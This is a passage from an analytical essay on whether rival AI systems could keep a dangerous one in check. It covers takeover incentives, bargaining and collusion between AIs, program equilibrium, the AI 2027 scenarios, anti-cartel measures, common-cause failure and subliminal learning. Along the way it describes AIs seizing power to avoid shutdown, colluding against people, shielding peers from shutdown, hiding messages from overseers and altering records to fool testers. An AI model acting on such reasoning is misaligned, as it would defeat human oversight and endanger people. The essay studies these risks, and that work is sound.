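The first term on the right-hand side is the value of all the AGI's rewards after a takeover, and the second is what it can expect if it stays under human control. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, a takeover is worth 99 and cooperation is worth 50.25, so the AGI would give up as much as 48.75 periods' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of being shut down. If people shut it down less readily, so that p was only 0.1%, it would give up no more than about 8. This supports the case for giving AI systems legal protection, but people would get that safety by using the off switch less.

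Saklakov makes two important assumptions. The first is that a takeover always succeeds, although rivals could make it fail. If failure left the AGI with nothing, it would need at least a 51% chance of success to justify an attempt that used up no resources, and a 71% chance if the attempt used up 20 units. The second assumption is that the AGI earns no more after taking over than before. If it could double its reward by seizing people's resources, it would give up as much as 98 units to take over even with no risk of shutdown. Rivals make an attack less attractive by lowering its chance of success, but a promise not to shut the AGI down doesn't reduce the resources it could gain.

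Saklakov models only one AGI and one human authority. He suggests without proof that a single AGI with a reason to seize power could destabilise a world with several AGIs. For example, one of two misaligned systems might attack people first to get ahead of the other.

### Whether competition breeds cooperation

The arguments so far hold the AI systems' goals fixed and vary only their incentives. Millidge considers whether competition could change the goals themselves. He points out that hard competition gave humans friendship and a sense of fairness, whereas many people fear it would leave AI systems caring only about growth. Groups whose members help each other tend to beat individuals who fight alone. To stay together, a group has to discourage cheating, and he thinks anger and envy evolved partly for that purpose. Working out the best response to every situation takes too much thought,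 so people rely on general rules such as "do not steal" and teach them to their children.

Millidge thinks AI systems might cooperate even better than people. They could communicate far more in a given time, remember every past dealing and perhaps read each other's thoughts. They have also learned from human writing, which contains many rules for cooperating. But this kind of cooperation requires parties that have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with each other, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Millidge acknowledges that AI systems might not meet all of these conditions. For instance, a system that could work out exactly when cheating would benefit it might never need a general rule against cheating.

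People and advanced AI systems would be even less likely to meet the conditions. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 3 to the AI, and cheating its partner is worth 5 once. After that the partner refuses to deal with it, and the AI gets a smaller amount, P, in every later round. It does better to keep cooperating if the next round counts for at least this fraction of the current one:

2 / (5 − P)

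If the AI's payoff without its partner, P, is only 1, cooperation is worthwhile as long as the AI values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If it can almost replace the partner, and P is 2.9, that fraction rises to about 95%. Once P reaches 3, the AI loses nothing by being alone, and no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. P might stay low for a long time when the partner is another AI of similar strength, but when the partners are people, it would rise with every job that machines learned to do.

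Systems could therefore develop admirable rules for treating one another and leave people out of them. Humans, for example, have strong cooperative instincts, yet Salib and Goldstein note that most consumers won't accept even small costs to prevent enormous suffering among farm animals. But people also look after pets and sometimes wild animals that can do nothing for them, so rules that evolved among equals can spread to weaker beings. AI systems might likewise find it simpler to follow a rule against killing than to work out every exception. Millidge doesn't claim to know how people would keep a place in such a world, but he suggests giving as many systems as possible decent values towards humans, and perhaps connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part.

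### How long the protections would last

Salib and Goldstein also consider how strong an AI would have to be before it had no reason to bargain. In their example, a war between people and AI systems would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any deal that gives them more. The same arithmetic shows what happens as people grow weaker:

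| AI systems' chance of winning | Resources the war would destroy | Share people could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 20% | 1–21% |
| 99% | 1% | 1–2% |

People who would almost certainly lose a war with an AI can still negotiate good terms if the war would be destructive enough. Salib and Goldstein conclude that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore people, because it would need to win quickly and with few losses, before they could ruin what it wanted. A rival AI willing to fight for people would also make the war more destructive. But an attack with a pathogen that left factories and data centres untouched would destroy little of what the AI wanted, so people would have less bargaining power.

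The protection that comes from wages may end first. It ends when the full cost of using an AI to do human work falls below the cost of keeping a person alive, which could happen well before any system was strong enough to win a war. The protection that comes from caution doesn't depend on human strength. It could outlast human labour by decades if AI systems stayed hard to interpret, or disappear within months if they learned to inspect each other reliably.

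Property law could last the longest, since it can protect owners who no longer do anything useful. It would weaken if AI progress slowed enough that no system expected to become obsolete, or if the systems found a dividing line between themselves and people that they all trusted to hold. Cooperative values might survive for a while after people had stopped being useful partners, as human affection for animals outlasts the animals' usefulness. How long would depend on how much of a disadvantage it was for a system to keep those values when its competitors did not.

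People and AI systems would also have to renegotiate any bargain as the balance of power changed. AI systems with a 90% chance of winning might agree to leave people a quarter of the world's resources, then want new terms when their chance reached 99%. No court could enforce the original agreement. Even so, 1% of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would equal today's entire economy. People could live very well on that share for as long as the systems that controlled the rest let them keep it.

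## How rival systems could come to terms with one another

Rival AI systems could bargain with a dangerous one, just as people could. The fifth system on the electricity grid could offer each of its four rivals some of the power it takes from homes and hospitals, and they might do better by accepting than by fighting, even if they were sure to win the fight. The third premise of the argument for containment is that rivals don't make such a deal.

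Collusion is cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats collusion as one of the main ways groups of AI systems can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. The risk of collusion complicates containment by rivals, which requires the systems to cooperate with each other against an attacker but never with the attacker.

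Rivals could make an explicit agreement, as companies do when they form a cartel. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices over many years, according to Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. Rivals could also cooperate tacitly, without any agreement. France's three mobile phone companies all held back from offering cheap plans until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. Or one system could manipulate another. The fifth system might feed false sensor readings to the hospital's system, which would then blame the power cut on a storm. A system might also shield another without any agreement or manipulation, as in peer preservation, where an AI disobeys its instructions in order to stop people from shutting down another AI.

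### Why a deal can beat a fight

Suppose the grid produces 100 units of electricity. People use 40, the fifth system uses 18 and its four rivals use 42 between them. None of the five cares about people. If the fifth system fought the others for the whole grid, the fight would destroy 20 units, and the fifth system would have a 30% chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, it would get 24 units and its rivals would get 56.

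The fifth system and its rivals would each prefer any deal that gives them more than they could expect from fighting. The fifth system could take between 24 and 44 units and leave the rest to its rivals, and people would get nothing. Together, the systems gain 20 units by not fighting and another 40 by leaving people out.

Rivals that care a little about people are harder to buy, and the rule for when a rival steps in can show how much harder. Without a payment, it steps in when a × H + S (the harm to people as the rival counts it, plus the threat to the rival itself) is greater than C, its cost of intervening. If the dangerous system offers a payment, B, for staying out, the rival intervenes only when:

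a × H + S − C > B

In the earlier example of a city losing power, the rival's net gain from intervening was 0.05 × 100 + 5 − 8 = 2, so an offer of 3 is enough to stop it from intervening.

The fifth system might not have to pay every rival. If it is strong enough to defeat any single rival, it needs to buy off only three, at a cost of 9 units. The deal is well worth making if the grid is worth 20 units to it. But if each rival's concern for people were twice as high, at 0.1, each would gain 7 by intervening. Buying off three would then cost more than 21 units, which is more than the grid is worth. A modest increase in concern can make bribery too expensive, though a dangerous system that stood to gain far more could still afford it.

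The rule also assumes that a rival will trade away anything if offered enough. People often refuse to trade some things for money, and developers might train a system to refuse any offer made in exchange for letting people die. The rule wouldn't describe that system, because no value of B would keep it out.

### What gets in the way of a deal

Human enemies often fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. One reason is hidden information. Suppose the fifth system believes its chance of winning is 60%, while its rivals put it at 30%. The fifth system will insist on at least 48 of the 100 units and its rivals on at least 56. Those demands add up to 104, so they can't agree. They could show each other their strength, but each has a reason to exaggerate it. And if a system's best weapon is a flaw that its rivals haven't noticed in their own software, demonstrating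 the weapon would let them fix the flaw.

Another obstacle is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. If the dangerous system promises a rival 3 units and then keeps the whole grid, no court will enforce the promise. A rival that would gain 2 by intervening should accept the promise only if it thinks the chance of its being kept is better than two in three.

Promises become even less reliable when power is shifting. Suppose everyone expects the fifth system's chance of winning a fight to rise from 30% to 60% within a year. Its rivals can expect 56 units if they fight today, but at most 52 if they wait, because the fifth system will then insist on at least 48. They therefore have a reason to fight now unless the fifth system can bind itself not to demand more later. This could be a severe problem for AI systems, because their relative strength might change in months.

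Relying on rival systems means relying on these obstacles. The strongest argument against the third premise is that advanced AI systems could get around the obstacles in ways that people can't.

### Programs that can read each other

A computer program can show another program its instructions, while a person can't prove what they will do. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out how this changes the prisoner's dilemma. For example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

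Tennenholtz has each player submit a program instead of choosing a move, and lets each program read the other. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects. Neither player can gain by switching programs, even though they play only once and no court enforces cooperation.

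The same method works in any game and with any number of players. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support every outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. But the theorem covers only the players who submit programs, so five AI systems could use the method either to keep the hospital running or to divide its electricity among themselves.

Requiring an exact match makes this kind of cooperation brittle, because two programs that do the same thing in different programming languages would defect against each other. Letting each program simulate the other doesn't obviously help, since the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to avoid this regress. Its simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof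 that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each is waiting for proof that the other will. To see why, suppose a proof existed that both cooperate. Each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so what it proved would be true. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate. They don't have to be written in the same language or even use the same system of logic. If the logic is sound, nobody can exploit a FairBot, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

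*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler alternative. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates what its opponent would do against it and copies that. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average instead of going on forever.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues see this as a waste, so they designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits programs that always cooperate. People who trusted an AI system without being able to read it would be in much the same position as those programs.

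Yudkowsky, one of FairBot's inventors, extended this reasoning to humans in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. Point 34 is that people can't take part in agreements between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about the systems' code. If 20 superintelligences with different goals share the world with humanity, the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Point 35 is about using one AI to check another. Suppose an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs tiny machines, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the designs for danger. The designer could commit itself to share half the universe with any checker that approves the designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve them, even if the two have never discussed it. The designer could also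 hide the code for a new superintelligence in the design, and a sufficiently clever checker would recognise that this superintelligence was programmed to divide the universe between them.

### What today's systems cannot do

These results rely on assumptions that today's AI systems don't meet. A program of a few lines is easy to read, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove much about how it will behave. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, so a rival couldn't predict it from a copy of the network alone. Companies also keep the numbers secret from their competitors. In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer runs exactly the programs that the players submitted, but outside such a game, a system could show its rivals one program and run another.

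AI systems could avoid some of these problems by writing ordinary programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read such programs. The models predicted whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled nearly every word that gave a clue. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a system that misread one program in eight would take a large risk if the program controlled everything it had.

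In another experiment, agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them, then read each other's code and rewrote their own over ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of the agents to use deception when it would help them. Those agents tried feints and other tricks but didn't do much better than their opponents. This fits the theory that open code makes cheating harder, but the agents could replace their programs after every round, so each program bound them for only one round. In an earlier experiment, AI agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's inner workings didn't end up cooperating.

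*A Common-Sense Case*, which compared AI systems to rival colonisers, argues that they wouldn't need any of this and puts more weight on how quickly the powerful can talk to each other. It imagines a member of a small tribe who tries to play two invading nations off against each other. One nation likes the offer and takes it home to consider. But before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet many times, learn what the tribe is planning and make each other better offers. AI systems might likewise exchange thousands of proposals while a human official reads the first. They might also hide messages in ordinary text. Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models used normal-looking sentences to pass each other secrets that an overseer couldn't detect.

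This argument is easier to believe than the one about proofs because it describes something that happens among people, but it is weaker. Fast negotiation helps when the parties disagree about terms, but it doesn't make their promises more binding. The colonial powers had a reason to keep their promises because they could expect to deal with each other for decades, whereas AI systems competing for a decisive advantage might not expect to deal with each other again.

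### The bargain in *AI 2027*

The best-known story of rival systems making a deal is the bad ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin answered. An American company called OpenBrain runs a superintelligence, Agent-5, and its Chinese competitor runs a weaker system, DeepCent-2. Both systems are misaligned and have different goals. DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. It keeps this secret and agrees to support Agent-5's interests against people if Agent-5 does the same for it.

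Each system then tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The two governments respond by giving their systems factories and armies of robots. In 2029, with both sides heavily armed, the systems propose peace. They offer to design a new AI together, Consensus-1, which would replace both systems and want both countries to flourish. People celebrate the treaty. But Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two systems' own goals, and a year later it removes the people in its way.

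A successor like this would solve the commitment problem, because neither system would have to trust the other to keep its word later. The handover would be the dangerous part, and *AI 2027* suggests that the two sides replace their systems gradually while each watches the other. If one side cheated when 30% of its computers were running the new AI, it would have to fight that 30% as well as everything its opponent had. Cheating would become less attractive as the replacement went on.

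This depends on strong assumptions. Both systems have to know how to build an AI with exactly the values they agreed on. People can't yet do this, as *AI 2027* accepts. Each system has to be able to check that the other hasn't tampered with the design. Governments have to let the systems write the treaty, and everyone else has to be incapable of noticing what it contains. The systems also have to find each other's goals tolerable. If both wanted to use every atom on Earth, they could still divide the rest of the universe, but a system in a hurry might not accept that.

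People can also benefit from a bargain if one of the parties cares about them. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the American superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and officials. The Chinese system, which is misaligned but weaker, agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space. The deal avoids a war, and people keep the Earth.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with help from the team behind *AI 2027*, explores what rivals might concede in such a deal. Two misaligned systems, Agent-4 and Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, yet they persuade an aligned system, Elara-3, to let them have three quarters of space. They can demand this much because their weapons could kill a great many people, which Elara-3 would mind far more than they would. Earlier in the story, the US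 government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws so much attention to Elara-3's odd behaviour that the human experts can't be sure which to believe.

A scenario can expose a gap in an argument, but it isn't evidence that any of this will happen, since its writers choose the events. This one exposes a problem with relying on rivals that care about people. Suppose the dangerous system threatens to do another 100 units of harm to people if a rival intervenes. A rival that gives harm to people a weight of 0.05 counts this as a loss of 5, on top of the 8 it would already lose by intervening. It would prevent harm it counts as 5 and remove a threat of 5 to itself, but it would lose 13, so it stays out. Caring more about people wouldn't change this, because the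 threatened harm is as large as the harm it would prevent. An indifferent rival would ignore the threat, but it would have stayed out anyway.

### Collusion without an agreement

AI systems can cooperate without negotiating or even communicating. Suppose two systems each take electricity from a different part of the city, and each could report the other. Each stays quiet as long as the other does. This might be the better choice if they expect many encounters, even though reporting might be better in a single encounter.

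The condition is the same as for honest cooperation between partners who keep meeting. If betraying a cooperating partner pays T, cooperating together pays R and defecting together pays P, collusion can last when a system gives the next round, compared with the current one, a weight of at least:

(T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is again 0.5, as long as each system expects its partner to keep quiet too. That condition is not hard to meet for systems that deal with each other every few seconds.

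Simple algorithms have been able to learn to collude for years. Idowu and colleagues describe an influential 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues had pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error learning method. Nobody told them to collude and they couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than competitive prices. In a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues, similar programs set prices for platforms that connect two groups of users. They also learned to collude reliably, especially where each group gained most from the other's presence.

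The programs in those studies were far simpler than a language model. In 2025, Keppo and colleagues found that language models colluded less when there were more of them and when they ran on different algorithms. This supports the case for having many varied systems but does not settle it. Every seller can see and copy a high price, but to cooperate tacitly in seizing a power grid, systems would have to work out a complicated plan, recognise each other's part in it and agree on who gets what. The pricing studies show that systems can collude without intending to, but they are weak evidence that systems could manage something so complicated without communicating.

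### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that many AI safety researchers have given up on rival systems too easily. He argues that they often assume superintelligent systems will inevitably collude, though nobody has produced a good argument for this. He considers collusion "fragile under conditions that are quite natural to implement".

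His conditions are the opposite of what a cartel needs. People should use many systems that differ in their training, knowledge and goals. The systems should communicate only through a few narrow channels, without sharing a memory or seeing each other's earlier decisions. Some should propose plans while others earn rewards for finding faults in them. A conspiracy fails if even one critic exposes it. If each critic has an independent 20% chance of doing so, a conspiracy has about an 11% chance of getting past ten critics and about a 1% chance of getting past twenty. If the critics were identical copies that always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 80% however many there were.

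Drexler thinks people could safely get superintelligent answers from systems they don't trust, and use them to plan and build strong defences before anyone attacks. Critics have asked what such carefully limited systems could do about a stronger, less limited one built by someone else a few months later. Drexler answers that the defenders would move first and could gather almost any amount of physical resources, so the stronger system could make any plans "but with limited effect".

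Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences are complete agents, each with long-term goals and able to study the others freely. Drexler describes components that people have chosen, separated and assigned to narrow tasks. He only has to show that some arrangement of systems would resist collusion, while Yudkowsky has to show that nearly every arrangement would fail. Drexler has the stronger argument on whether such an arrangement is possible, at least for systems that can't yet read each other's code.

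But the colleague who trusted the four rival companies was relying on a situation much closer to the one Yudkowsky describes. Competing companies sell systems that use the internet, remember earlier conversations and deal with each other repeatedly. Nobody has set these systems up so that they can't collude, and customers will pay for many of the features that make collusion easier. Drexler's argument supports checks that somebody designs on purpose, but it doesn't show that a market would produce them.

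### What the fight against cartels suggests

Governments have long experience breaking up conspiracies between companies that would all gain by keeping quiet. In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues reviewed the methods governments use and asked how each could apply to AI systems.

Sanctions make collusion less profitable. For AI systems, these could include lower rewards during training, the loss of certain tools or a ban from a market. When Chica and colleagues penalised their pricing programs for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply and almost disappeared when the penalty was large enough.

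Leniency gives each conspirator a reason to confess first. The truck maker MAN told the European Commission about a cartel it belonged to and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. The first AI system to hand over the records of a conspiracy could get similar immunity, and other systems could earn bounties for spotting suspicious behaviour. A 2023 proposal by Banerjee would protect the income of the first pricing program to undercut the others, but only if they then tried to punish it with price cuts of their own. If the guarantee worked as intended, every program would rush to cut its price first, and the guarantee would never have to pay out.

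Monitoring means checking messages, prices and other behaviour for signs of collusion, with random audits so that systems can't tell when somebody is looking closely. Market design makes collusion harder to keep up. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member undercut the others without their noticing in time. Platforms for AI systems could delay information about competitors, bring in new participants and change who deals with whom.

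The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of what some of these measures could achieve. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, they raise the weight that a system must give to the next round for collusion to last:

| Change to the game | Lowest weight at which collusion can last |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 |
| Partners take one more round to notice a betrayal | 0.71 |
| A reward of 4 for exposing a partner | 0.75 |
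| A 40% chance each round that a new partner arrives who knows nothing of the past | 0.83 |
| A reward of 16 for exposing a partner | 0.90 |

These are useful increases, but a patient system could still collude in every case. Stopping a system that valued the next round 99% as much as the current one would take either a very large reward or a combination of measures. Large rewards might also lead systems to file false reports about their competitors, or to take turns colluding and confessing so that each could collect the reward.

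Other difficulties come from the nature of AI systems. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1% of a banned model's parameters and release it under a new name, with a clean record. Investigators might be unable to tell which system started a conspiracy, or whether there was one, since systems with similar training can behave alike without coordinating. Punishing all coordination would also stop systems from working together for good reasons. People can't review millions of interactions a day, so they would need other AI systems to monitor them, and those systems could have the same weaknesses.

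Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that auditors can inspect and test a program if they can read it. But rival systems that can read each other's programs can also use them to coordinate, which is how program equilibrium works. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing price rises they hadn't committed to, because rivals could use the announcements to coordinate. A similar rule for AI might give inspectors, but not competitors, access to a system's code and records. That would also make it harder for honest rivals to detect a dangerous system themselves.

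All these measures work only if someone can enforce them. The Commission could fine the truck makers because they couldn't move their factories beyond the reach of European courts. A fine or a ban might have little effect on an AI system that already controlled a city's electricity. Anti-collusion measures are therefore much more useful before any system becomes that powerful, while companies still depend on customers and regulators, and people can still switch a system off.

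Measures that rely on variety also need systems that really differ. Idowu and colleagues recommend using systems with different designs, training methods and suppliers, because systems built on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same unspoken arrangement. If all five companies on the grid had adapted one model, their systems might reach such an arrangement without exchanging any messages.

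## How many systems could fail for the same reason

Rival systems can fail together without any arrangement, even an unspoken one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at hospitals, airlines and banks that had little else in common. If the four companies that were supposed to protect the hospital all ran the same security software, one such update could disable all their systems at once. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several systems go wrong together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a training source. The fourth premise of the argument for containment is that this won't happen to the rivals when people need them.

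### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of going wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five go wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if half of each system's risk comes from a single cause that affects all of them, that cause alone makes all five fail in about 5% of cases. Total failure is then about 5,000 times as likely, even though each system's own risk is still 10%.

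Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each system's risk that comes from shared causes. If p is each system's chance of failure and n is the number of systems, then approximately:

chance that all fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as the number of systems grows, but the first doesn't depend on the number of systems at all. With p at 10%, the chance that every system fails is:

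| Share of risk from shared causes (β) | Two systems | Five systems | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Going from five systems to ten is almost worthless once there is any shared cause worth mentioning.

The figures look worse for containment than the table suggests, because the argument starts from a world in which one system has already gone wrong. If failures are independent, the chance that the other four have gone wrong too is one in 10,000. If β is a half, that chance is about 50%, since half the time the dangerous system went wrong for a reason that applies to all of them. Shared causes do have one advantage. Failures bunch together, so the chance that at least one of the five goes wrong falls from 41% to a little over a quarter. But when one did go wrong, people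 would be much less likely to have help from the others.

The model is crude, because a real flaw might affect three systems out of five, and nobody knows what β is for advanced AI. An old experiment with ordinary software is a good reason not to assume that β is low just because the systems come from separate companies.

### When 27 people wrote the same program

Designers of aircraft and railways hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. This works well if different programmers make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of that condition. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, worked separately from the same specification, each writing a program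 to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 joint failures if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points in a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked for only one. The students also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

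A second program was still a useful check. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. That is about 35 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently, but the second program was right in about 98% of those cases. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be much less reliable than people had calculated, not that it was useless.

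Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond the one small problem they tested. Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the attacks misdescribed it. An argument by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli is harder to dismiss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that experiments can't establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare, because nobody can run enough tests. The same is true of AI catastrophes, which people can't repeat enough times to see how many systems fail together.

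The experiment is relevant to AI because the students made the same mistakes without copying one another. They did so because the same parts of the problem were difficult for everyone. Building an AI system that reliably cares about people is far harder than geometry, and the companies attempting it use more similar materials than the students did. Knight and Leveson also chose their tests at random, so they rarely came across an input that made eight programs fail. The AI case is worse because a dangerous system could deliberately search for an input that makes many others fail.

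### How alike AI systems' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, pairs agreed on 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

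Models from the same company agreed more often. The mistakes of accurate models were also more alike than those of inaccurate ones, even when different companies had built the models on different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

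In a simulated job market, twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every employer, but around 20% were. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere, but applicants still had far fewer than twenty separate chances.

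Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 of the 18 percentage points between 82% and full agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and which wrong answers they choose. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

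Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. One large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a bigger Meta model's, although the Meta model was better. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues found in their own data. A rival system asked to check the fifth system's plan for the grid could approve it for the same reason, without intending to deceive anyone.

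In these tests, models could choose the same wrong answer without sharing any training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some questions also have the wrong answer marked as correct. Highly accurate models that answer those questions correctly are counted as making the same error, which could explain part of the trend. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, but it would be surprising if the similarity had disappeared, given how closely models agreed in 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

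### Models that learn from other models

The systems are similar most obviously because developers train them on much the same public text and refine them with much the same methods. A growing share of the training material also comes from other AI systems. In distillation, developers use the answers of a strong "teacher" model to train a "student", which is usually smaller and cheaper. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that people now commonly use distillation to create training data.

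On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the news site MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The computer security news site CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

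AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that US officials raised Chinese developers' distillation of US models at private talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap with the US. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms and data. In one published case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

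Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, both helps and hurts containment. It keeps rivals close behind the leader, which makes it harder for any system to outrun the rest. But the rivals have then learned from the system they are supposed to contain, so they may share its flaws.

### Whether a student inherits its teacher's goals

A student model might pick up its teacher's traits as well as its skills. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that this can happen even through data unrelated to the trait. In one example, the researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that hinted at the trait and trained a student on the rest. That student showed a stronger preference for owls than one trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Misalignment could spread in the same way, and traits could also pass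 through computer code or written reasoning.

The effect did not appear between models that had started training from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. When a teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's. If this were the only way traits spread, they could pass between models with the same ancestor, but there would be little risk of them passing between models that two companies had each trained from scratch.

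Researchers debated this effect for much of 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but found that it varied a great deal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, one Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and nearly absent in Ministral, a French model. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured.

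Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They attributed the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, and found that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, a student named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same standing instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without them. Before training, it had named wolves 9% of the time.

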